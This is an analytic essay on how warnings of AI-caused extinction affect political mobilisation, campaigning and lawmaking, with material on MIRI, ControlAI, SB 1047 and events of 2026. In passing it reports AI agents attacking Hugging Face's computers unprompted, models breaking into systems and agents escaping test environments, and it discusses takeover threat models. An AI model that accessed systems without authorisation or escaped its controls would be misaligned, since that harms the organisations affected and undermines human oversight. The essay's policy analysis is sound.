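# Effects of the existential-risk narrative about AI on political mobilisation and public security

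## The narrative and the effects in dispute

The existential-risk narrative about artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that AI's chief danger is human extinction or humanity's permanent loss of control over its future. For years it circulated mostly among philosophers and a few computer scientists. Since 2023, heads of the largest AI companies, prizewinning researchers and campaign groups have presented it to the public and asked governments to act on it. Some of them think governments will not act until someone tells them what is at stake. Their opponents reply that talk of extinction distracts from harms people already suffer, gives states an excuse for emergency powers, or leaves people feeling powerless.

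### What the narrative claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set the usual meaning of "existential risk" in 2002. *Existential Risks* defines it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive but can never again decide what happens to them. The definition excludes nearly everything that historians call a catastrophe. Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons as "endurable" because humanity could recover, though he insists that endurable does not mean acceptable. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter in the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that the definition therefore excludes genocide.

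The distinction between existential and other risks also matters for public security, because a measure that greatly reduces one danger might not affect the other. An AI-assisted attack that shut a country's hospitals for a month, for example, could kill thousands of people without being an existential risk. The concept's boundaries are also unclear. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys rival definitions, which differ, for instance, over whether a catastrophe depends on how the future turns out or on the prospects that remain at the time. In public debate, the phrase "loss of control" causes the most confusion. It can mean that a company's software got out of a test environment or that humanity permanently lost its say, and only the second meaning belongs to the existential-risk narrative.

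The narrative combines four claims: the danger is extinction or permanent loss of control, it may come soon, people are causing it, and policy can prevent it. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, made all four within days. According to the International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", blamed companies for racing each other, and suggested a temporary ban on improving AI models.

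Other speakers make weaker claims. The best-known statement on AI extinction, from 2023, gives no date. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), illustrates his worries with a swarm of AI programs that takes over the internet and does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which would be dreadful but far short of extinction. Coxon told CNN that the systems of 2026 carry no risk of ending humanity, and that he fears successors that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

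These differences matter when assessing the effects of "the narrative". A listener might respond more to how soon the disaster is expected than to how large the loss would be. A version in which policy cannot prevent the disaster gives nobody a reason to write to a legislator. Political mobilisation therefore depends largely on efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and that one's own part in it matters.

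### From Bostrom's book to September 2026

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wide readership, and New Humanist, a British magazine, calls the book an often-cited early wake-up call. The fear is that a machine far cleverer than people might have goals that diverge from theirs, and that almost any goal would give it a reason to gather resources and remove obstacles, including people.

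The campaign for government action gained momentum in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. The institute counts 31,810 signatures. The letter raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as asking whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization".

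A much shorter statement followed two months later. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Leaders of Meta did not sign.

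The organisers were open about the effect they wanted. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* says that people find the most severe risks hard to talk about, and that the one-sentence statement is meant to open up discussion and make it common knowledge how many experts take those risks seriously. Their online announcement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, refers to the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without looking odd. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, told the Australian broadcaster ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. These aims concern who hears and believes the warning, and the statement itself does not propose any particular law.

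Later versions of the narrative included stronger demands. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his colleague Nate Soares stated the starkest version in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The same year, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it. The institute reports about 134,000 signatures on the statement.

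By the summer of 2026, people warning about AI could point to events as well as arguments. In July, a swarm of AI agents (programs that pursue a task over many steps with little supervision) that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Coxon resigned in early September. Researchers including Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI with similar complaints in 2024, as NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* recounts. This time, people who kept their jobs agreed in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks added that more senior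 employees were more concerned.

Days later Amodei published his essay, in which he asks companies to slow, but not halt, the improvement of their models and to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Altman agreed to give evaluators this access. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that this doesn't commit him to any policy. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked governments to make international coordination a top priority.

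Amodei still thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

### Why a true warning can still do harm

The effects of spreading these warnings are a separate question from whether the warnings are true. Someone who accepts a true warning that extinction is five years away may conclude that voting is pointless, while a false warning can prompt useful precautions. The pause letter also asked for outside audits, systems that help people tell synthetic material from real, and legal liability when AI causes harm. A country that adopted these measures out of a mistaken fear of extinction would still have them in place when fraudsters began using AI.

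Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, argues that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, but that undue alarm could also lead to bad outcomes and missed opportunities. New Humanist makes the second point more strongly, arguing that if the fear is mistaken, the fear itself is the danger, because frightened democracies turn to emergency powers and suspend freedoms. Whether the narrative is true still matters when someone has to weigh a burdensome measure, because a restriction that looks absurd if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million may look reasonable if it is one in ten.

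Arguments about motive often get mixed up with both questions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed that the industry slow down. A commentary at GZERO Media allows that executives feel some legitimate concern, but adds that talk of all-powerful models excites investors and that slower development suits companies short of money and data centres. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon, by contrast, left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. A speaker's motive can affect how much to trust them but not whether the claim is true, though an audience that suspects a sales pitch may well stop listening.

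### The chain from exposure to protection

For the narrative to make anyone safer by way of public opinion, a good many things have to go right in turn.

| Link | What has to happen | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | People come across the message | Audience figures, press coverage |
| Belief | They accept that AI could cause extinction or permanent loss of control | Answers about how likely it is |
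| Concern | The prospect worries them | Answers about worry |
| Salience | They rank it high among the problems that decide their votes or attention | Rankings against prices, health or crime |
| Action | They vote, petition, campaign or legislate because of it | Votes, letters, donations, bills |
| Policy | A government adopts a rule or spends money as a result | Laws, budgets, enforcement |
| Protection | Attacks and failures do less damage than they otherwise would | Incident records, tests of defences |

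Mobilisation means action taken to change policy, though people use the word loosely in this debate. Worrying or telling a pollster that one supports regulation does not count. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views by Mint's count, which is a great deal of exposure but is not in itself mobilisation.

An invented case shows how a message can raise belief and worry with little effect on political priorities or action. A campaign group shows a two-minute film about extinction to 1,000 voters in one town. Before the film, 200 of them think AI could end humanity. Afterwards 400 do, and 350 say it worries them. The group then asks the same people which issues will decide their vote. AI comes eleventh, as it did before the film, behind rents, hospital waits and the price of food. Three people write to their representative. A researcher who measured only belief and worry would overestimate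 the film's political effect.

Suppose the representative takes those three letters more seriously than most would and pushes through a law requiring a licence to train a very large model. The next winter, criminals use a small model, which is free to download and outside the law's scope, to lock the town's hospital out of its records. The film has led to a policy that did not protect anyone in the hospital.

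The narrative can also influence policy without reaching the public. A minister who reads the 2023 statement and trusts its signatories can act on it even if no voter has heard of it, and New Humanist describes the contest over AI law as taking place in drafting rooms and regulatory hearings. The narrative can therefore have power even when the public is indifferent, and a new law does not prove that it mobilised anyone.

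### Rival framings

The same chain applies to other descriptions of AI's dangers. The present-harms framing prioritises dangers people already experience, such as job loss, harm to children, bias, fraud and surveillance. In the national-security framing, the main danger is that a hostile state or group gains or misuses AI first. The resilience framing treats AI as a powerful but ordinary technology and holds that stronger defences and faster recovery protect people better than controlling who may build it.

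Few real messages use only one of these framings. President Trump's line "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which GZERO Media quotes, is a nearly pure example of national-security framing. But the press release for the extinction statement also calls it crucial to address harms that people around the world already feel, and Amodei's essay covers loss of control, bioterrorism, economic disruption and the ambitions of authoritarian states. When a message that mixes framings moves an audience, it is hard to tell which framing had the effect.

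### What the evidence can show about cause

Researchers study these links in three main ways. Survey experiments are the best of these for showing cause, but they cover the shortest part of the chain. Researchers randomly assign participants different texts, so a difference between the groups' later answers comes from either the text or luck, and researchers can use statistics to estimate the role of luck. Field's study of AI experts is a small example. He emailed 1,090 people, and 111 answered. Each read one randomly chosen passage: a summary of the fears by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older essay by the technologist Bill Joy on the dangers of other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, as a baseline, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Before and after reading, they rated their agreement with nine statements,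 including "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

A design like this can show whether a passage shifts opinion in the minutes after reading, but not whether the shift lasts a week, survives a rebuttal or leads anyone to attend a meeting. With fewer than thirty readers per passage, it would miss small effects, and the one in ten people who replied may have been unusually interested in the subject. Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety concepts, and he infers that explaining the concepts better would help. That may be right, but the knowledge was not randomly assigned, and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

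Repeated polls can track changes in opinion across a whole population, but they seldom show what caused them. YouGov found that the share of Britons who put AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7 to 17 per cent between 2022 and 2023, according to New Humanist, but ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared within about six months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate. Question wording also affects the results. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI advances cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question specified humanity losing control of AI, the typical answer was 10 per cent, even though this is one way the first outcome could happen and so cannot be more likely.

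A policy history traces who said what to whom, and in what order, before a government or company acted. It is the method suited to studying effects on laws and budgets, and it can sometimes rule out an explanation, since a warning cannot have caused a measure that was drafted earlier. But it cannot show whether Britain would have founded its AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) without the 2023 extinction statement.

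The same difficulty applies to the summer of 2026. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their training. Nolan reports that the companies acted partly in response to such concerns, but they were also investigating break-ins by their own models. Amodei says he wants to slow down because of the Hugging Face attack and the growing speed of AI progress. The order of events is consistent with either the warnings or the break-ins having led the companies to act.

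Protection is even harder to trace, because an attack that never happened leaves no record. For attacks that did happen, investigators can often establish which tools the attackers used and whether the measure in question would have hindered them.

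## The view that governments act only when told what is at stake

Campaigners who want the risk of extinction named openly ask governments for drastic measures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in 2023, wants a treaty to pause it. On this view, no government would do either to reduce fraud or stop pupils cheating, so a campaigner who talks only about fraud has already given up on the treaty.

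### The case for candour

MIRI (2024) made the case most fully, in its communications strategy. MIRI expects compromise among legislators to weaken any bill meant to prevent human extinction. It argues that legislators will pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that machines cleverer than people, with goals nobody intended, would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI claims that many people at more diplomatic organisations privately agree but say something weaker in public. It accepts that speaking bluntly may mean fewer invitations in the short run.

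*ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) argues that preventing superintelligence would take money, diplomatic leverage and sustained attention from capable people, and that only deep awareness of the danger would justify a state in committing them. ControlAI, a campaign group that lobbies legislators in Britain, North America and Germany, wants agreements modelled on those against the spread of nuclear weapons. An invented example shows why the size of the stakes matters so much to this argument. Suppose a halt would cost a country 2 per cent of its income every year for a decade. That would be a bad bargain if it only prevented fraud worth a tenth of a per cent, but most people would pay it to remove a one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies. The weakness of the argument is that a minister who puts the chance of extinction near zero has no reason to commit any resources.

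MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay by Nate Soares, argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who sounds ashamed of their fear teaches listeners to find it shameful. Soares says listeners also notice when the remedy doesn't fit the danger. He asks why people who really thought everyone might die would write a bill proposing annual reports. He thinks politicians find this suspicious and conclude that the bill is about something else.

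His evidence is thin, though he is open about how he gathered it. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time, a remarkable result for a book with that title. But most elected officials declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised it in private would not do so in public. It is also unclear whether the endorsers want what he and Yudkowsky want. On the book's website, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* quotes R.P. Eddy, a former director on the White House National Security Council, telling readers to "Demand the guardrails", which milder campaigners also ask for.

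The organisations that warn of extinction also disagree about what should follow from the warning. The Center for AI Safety warned of extinction in its 2023 statement, but its lobbying arm then co-sponsored a California bill, SB 1047, that Soares considered far too timid. The Future of Life Institute combined its warning with milder concerns in the pause letter. Of the three, only MIRI predicts that a mild message will fail.

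### What British lawmakers agreed to sign

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the fairly candid briefings that García Martínez of ControlAI gave British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" invites the reply "How so?", and she felt that a policy adviser lacked the standing to answer it alone. So she first hands over the 2023 extinction statement and lets the politician read the list of signatories. She then explains how companies train these systems and why their makers don't fully understand them. Some politicians object that chief executives are hyping their products to attract investment. She answers that academic scientists give the same warning, and that some employees were willing to forfeit millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

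ControlAI's meetings with lawmakers are one of the few cases where an observer can trace the 2023 statement's influence on a politician's decision. People had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would support such strong wording, but one in three of the lawmakers it met did.

The rate later rose to nearly one in two, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author. By May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatories from several parties, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three full-time advisers had done most of the work.

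A lawmaker could sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* while thinking extinction very unlikely, so signing commits them to less than one might infer from these numbers. The first paragraph reports that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority, which is true whatever one thinks of the risk. The second praises specialised AI, then claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The last asks the government to deliver binding regulation that it had already promised.

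Two members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI, compared the campaign with eight others and judged it among the fastest in recent British politics. They declare the conflict of interest. Their headline comparison favours ControlAI because it counts peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Only about half of the 93 Westminster signatories are MPs, which works out at roughly 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won the support of 192 MPs in about five and a half years, also roughly 35 a year. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, gained 87 in about twelve months.

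Matching Zero Hour is still impressive for a group that began with an unfamiliar issue and no contacts in Parliament. But the figures can't show that warning of extinction persuades lawmakers better than a milder warning, because no comparison group heard about fraud or lost jobs instead. Politicians who accept a 45-minute meeting about AI may also be easier to persuade than those who ignore the email.

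The signatures have led to some parliamentary action, including two debates in the House of Lords. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Sobel has also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills of this kind very rarely become law without government support. ControlAI's campaign is the most candid in Britain, but it switched to the national-security framing when it wrote the bill, which defines the forbidden systems by the damage they could do to the security of the United Kingdom.

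Ministers have more influence than backbenchers over what happens next, but the campaign had hardly any access to them. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI.

Most of this is mobilisation of elites. Andrea counts more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States who used the group's tools to send their lawmakers over 160,000 messages. That is public mobilisation, but lgonza and the co-author estimate that it accounts for perhaps five to ten of the 125 signatures in Britain. Their comparison includes a campaign that worked through the public instead. In 2005 Friends of the Earth began the Big Ask, which got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs about climate change. Eighteen months later the government's programme included a bill, which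 became law in 2008.

By July 2026 an AI minister was attending the British cabinet. Luciana Berger, the peer who leads ControlAI's campaign in Parliament, called the appointment significant in an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). Asked what success would mean, she named recognition of superintelligence as a security threat and heavy investment in Britain's own AI, though a government could easily make the investment without recognising the threat.

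### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The best evidence that the narrative helped to create a public institution comes from Britain in 2023. That October, a week before the international summit at Bletchley Park, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted the extinction statement in a speech announcing the AI Safety Institute. He added that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk yet.

The statement can't have caused the original spending, because Sunak's government had promised £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, a month before the statement appeared. The institute grew out of that taskforce. ChatGPT and the pause letter both came before the promise, and either might have prompted it.

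The purpose of the money seems to have changed after April. The government first presented the taskforce largely as a way to build British capability in the newest models and spread their use. By the autumn, its main job was to test other people's models for dangerous abilities. In the intervening months, the extinction statement was published and Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Ministers may have changed course because of the warnings, because they realised that Britain couldn't outspend American companies, or both.

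The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued a non-binding declaration at the summit. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and did not mention extinction. The institute had staff and a budget but could not compel companies to hand over models, so it has depended on agreements with developers.

### What survives the drafting of a law

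The European Union's AI Act is legally binding on companies. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, had no special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models. Negotiators added them in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and that year's public warnings. Under the Act, a model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble lists problems of human control among the possible risks, along with chemical weapons, bias and disinformation. The code of practice that followed in 2025 treats loss of control as a separate category.

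Only a small part of the narrative survived. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, analysed official AI texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They linked words that tend to occur within fifteen words of each other and measured which had the most links. In the European texts, these were terms such as "high risk", "AI system" and "fundamental rights". The word most closely associated with "safety" was "health" in Europe, "robustness" in the United States and "stability" in China. Extinction appears in none of their lists of leading terms.

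Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to regulate different things. Their method can't show why lawmakers wrote the laws. A fatal fire can lead to a building code that covers only the width of staircases, and counting the code's words would not reveal the fire. But the results count against MIRI's hope that lawmakers who grasp the danger will write it into law, because officials turned whatever alarm they felt into the kinds of rules they already knew how to write.

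The two theories of persuasion clashed in California over SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soares describes it as more or less a requirement to file annual safety reports, but that understates it. Developers would also have had to be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over mass casualties or damage of $500 million or more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

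Soares had urged the drafters to say plainly that AI could cause extinction and to demand strong, enforceable rules. After the veto, a friend who had helped write the bill concluded that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares disagreed, pointing to Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance, who described AI regulation as helping China or large incumbent companies. He took this as proof that politicians had not heard the message about extinction, but neither man had a vote on the California bill. Soares concedes in MIRI's essay that he and his friend each read the episode as support for what they already believed, so it could not settle the argument.

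Newsom's explanation fits neither theory well. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He may have had other reasons for the veto, since technology companies had lobbied hard for it. But if his stated reason was the real one, he doubted that the bill would protect people, and stronger warnings about extinction would not have addressed that doubt.

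A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, by the same state senator. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, but it dropped the earlier requirement to build in a way to shut models down. The law defines a catastrophe as more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident, and includes a model escaping its developer's control as one possible cause. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that made it milder and closer to California's law.

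Campaigners who favour blunt warnings are right that milder messages lead to weaker laws. But these laws, such as California's SB 53, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents, are still binding, and blunter warnings have not produced a comparable American law. A supporter of MIRI would answer that incident reports are useless once a superintelligent system has taken over, so such a law doesn't count as partial success. That argument depends on the prediction that a takeover will happen. SB 53 is still worth having for someone worried about an attack that kills a hundred people.

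### The retreats of 2025 and early 2026

Governments that had spoken of catastrophe in 2023 soon turned to other topics. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order requiring developers to report their largest training runs. In February, the successor to the Bletchley AI Safety Summit was held in Paris as the AI Action Summit. Vance, now vice-president, said there that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Britain and the United States refused to sign the summit's declaration.

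Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said it would concentrate on crime and national security and would not work on bias. García Martínez quotes Kyle telling the Munich Security Conference that same month that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", so the renaming weakened the present-harms framing more than the existential-risk narrative.

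In 2023, the year its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the extinction statement, Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell short. It removed the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An essay Amodei published seven months later showed that the company's leaders still believed in the danger. They had dropped a measure that followed from that belief but could have held them back while rivals carried on. The case supports campaigners who distrust promises and want binding law, but it also counts against the idea that people who understand the stakes will accept the sacrifices.

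By the following month, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) remarked that "we just stopped talking about the end of the world". This is only an impression, but it roughly fits the official record. If it is right, SB 53, the RAISE Act and most of ControlAI's signatures came after extinction had faded from general conversation. They seem to owe more to persistent work by a few organisations and legislators than to public alarm.

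### Warnings, break-ins and promises in 2026

Visible progress in AI had begun to prompt the US government to act before the summer's incidents. In June 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process by which developers share their most advanced models with the government before release. The July attack on Hugging Face and "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that AI company employees signed that month, came too late to explain the order. Anthropic had already judged one of its models, Mythos, too dangerous for general release because of its skill at hacking. An official could see the use of early access to such a model without having read anything about extinction.

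After July the explanations become hard to separate. Members of both parties in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. ExecutiveGov reports that ten House members from both parties urged their leaders in September to speed up AI oversight bills, citing AI agents escaping from controlled environments. The extinction statement had been available to cite for the previous three years.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September, reflects the existential-risk narrative in the danger it addresses. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a forbidden system partly by its ability "to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". Advanced development would stop until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to twenty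 years, and companies could face dissolution. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* quotes Sanders calling AI "an existential threat to humanity".

Dissolving a company is a remedy as large as the stated danger, as the case for candour predicts. A leaked test environment alone would not lead anyone to propose it. But MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when Sanders' office explained why the law was necessary now, it listed the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Plausibly, the remedy came from the existential-risk narrative, and the break-ins prompted Sanders to propose it when he did.

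The bill's supporters include employees of the companies it would restrain. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules.

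Amodei asked for less in his September essay and had more influence in Washington, yet Trump rejected the essay at once. GZERO Media reports that Trump dismissed people who wanted regulation as conspiracy theorists and traitors, and said all AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) President". The head of one of the country's leading AI companies, supported by other company heads, had told him what was at stake, but he objected that slowing down would hand the lead to China.

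China's government was no more receptive to talk of doom. It complained of "fearmongering", and according to GZERO Media, its worries about AI were espionage and threats to the Communist Party's hold on power. GZERO also saw little room for an agreement to slow research. Within about two weeks, however, the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which promise an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and a channel for dealing with incidents.

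The name "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not evidence that the existential-risk narrative had reached the top of both governments. Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, including chatbots. Beijing's version of the text just uses "AI".

When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they discussed a narrower form of control over AI. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that AI should not act on its own in major military operations, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so part of this agreement predates the warnings of 2026.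 Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists other aims Bessent gave before the trip, including sharing methods for testing advanced models and alerting each other to serious incidents. He also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several find that the atomic bomb briefly made radical ideas respectable. Between 1944 and 1951, statesmen seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, and the United States proposed such a scheme, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations. Governments already knew in 1946 what nuclear weapons could do, but the plan failed. According to one account in the review, the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. The same account holds that a treaty against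 the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from preventing others from getting the bomb. If that account is right, understanding the stakes may lead governments to negotiate, but they will not reach an agreement until each side thinks restraint serves its own interests.

Four days after announcing the dialogue with China, the White House reached an agreement with the companies. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes voluntary standards, independent audits and a planned ten-member board to oversee safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On the same occasion, Trump backed building data centres rapidly despite objections from local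 communities. Those objections are the clearest sign of public pressure in the events surrounding the accord, and they were not about extinction.

So Trump had not changed his mind about brakes. The companies gave up little and got presidential support for construction, so their commercial interests explain the accord at least as well as fear does. Those interests explain the July letter much less well, because its signatories work for companies that would have to slow down. The break-ins best explain what the accord contains. Its central technical commitment commits companies to making sure that their models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and such access is roughly what went wrong at Hugging Face. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta talked at the White House about building public confidence, and that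 the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

The AI accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a meeting on 3 December at which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to form internal monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping to the accord. As long as the accord remains voluntary, a company does not break the law by missing a deadline.

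## The view that extinction talk distracts from present harms

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that attention to extinction reduces attention to AI's present harms. Critics of the existential-risk narrative have complained about this kind of neglect since 2023. They argue that governments, funders and newsrooms have limited time and money, and that talk of extinction draws both away from people whom AI has already hurt. For example, the accord that President Trump reached with the AI companies in September 2026 is mainly about keeping the most advanced models under control. It offers little to someone whom the police arrest because facial recognition software matched the wrong face.

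The worry that extinction talk distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* reports one expert's view that superintelligence is easy to talk about because it makes for vivid stories, which doesn't mean that it poses the greatest risk.

### The critics' case

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote the best-known statement of this view in March 2023, days after the pause letter, and Gebru's research institute published it (DAIR, 2023). They were replying to the letter, which had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. They welcomed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted attention to go to companies that exploit workers and take data without paying for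 it, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

Part of their argument would hold even if attention were unlimited. They wrote that talk of "powerful digital minds" encourages people to treat software as an agent and forget who built it. If a bank's program turns down loan applicants because of where they live, the bank and its supplier are responsible, but people who have learned to fear machines with intentions of their own may blame the program. The four also objected to AI researchers setting priorities on behalf of artists, gig workers and the people companies pay to filter traumatic material out of a model's output.

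Mitchell and her co-authors overstated one point when they wrote that the pause letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The letter asked about propaganda and lost jobs and called for legal liability. AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* argued more carefully that misinformation, safety and effects on work are real risks, but not in the way the letter implied. Part of Mitchell's own objection, quoted in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, was that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

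Alex Hanna, also of Gebru's institute, and Bender applied the argument to regulators in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care. As an example of misdirected regulation, they cite the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they describe as toothless and as hinting at apocalypse. The promises were unenforceable, but they included research on bias and privacy, so they are a poor example of present harms being neglected.

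A 2023 *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies that the bigger a possible disaster, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious discussion. That is a good reason to talk about extinction, but it doesn't settle whether doing so draws attention away from present harms.

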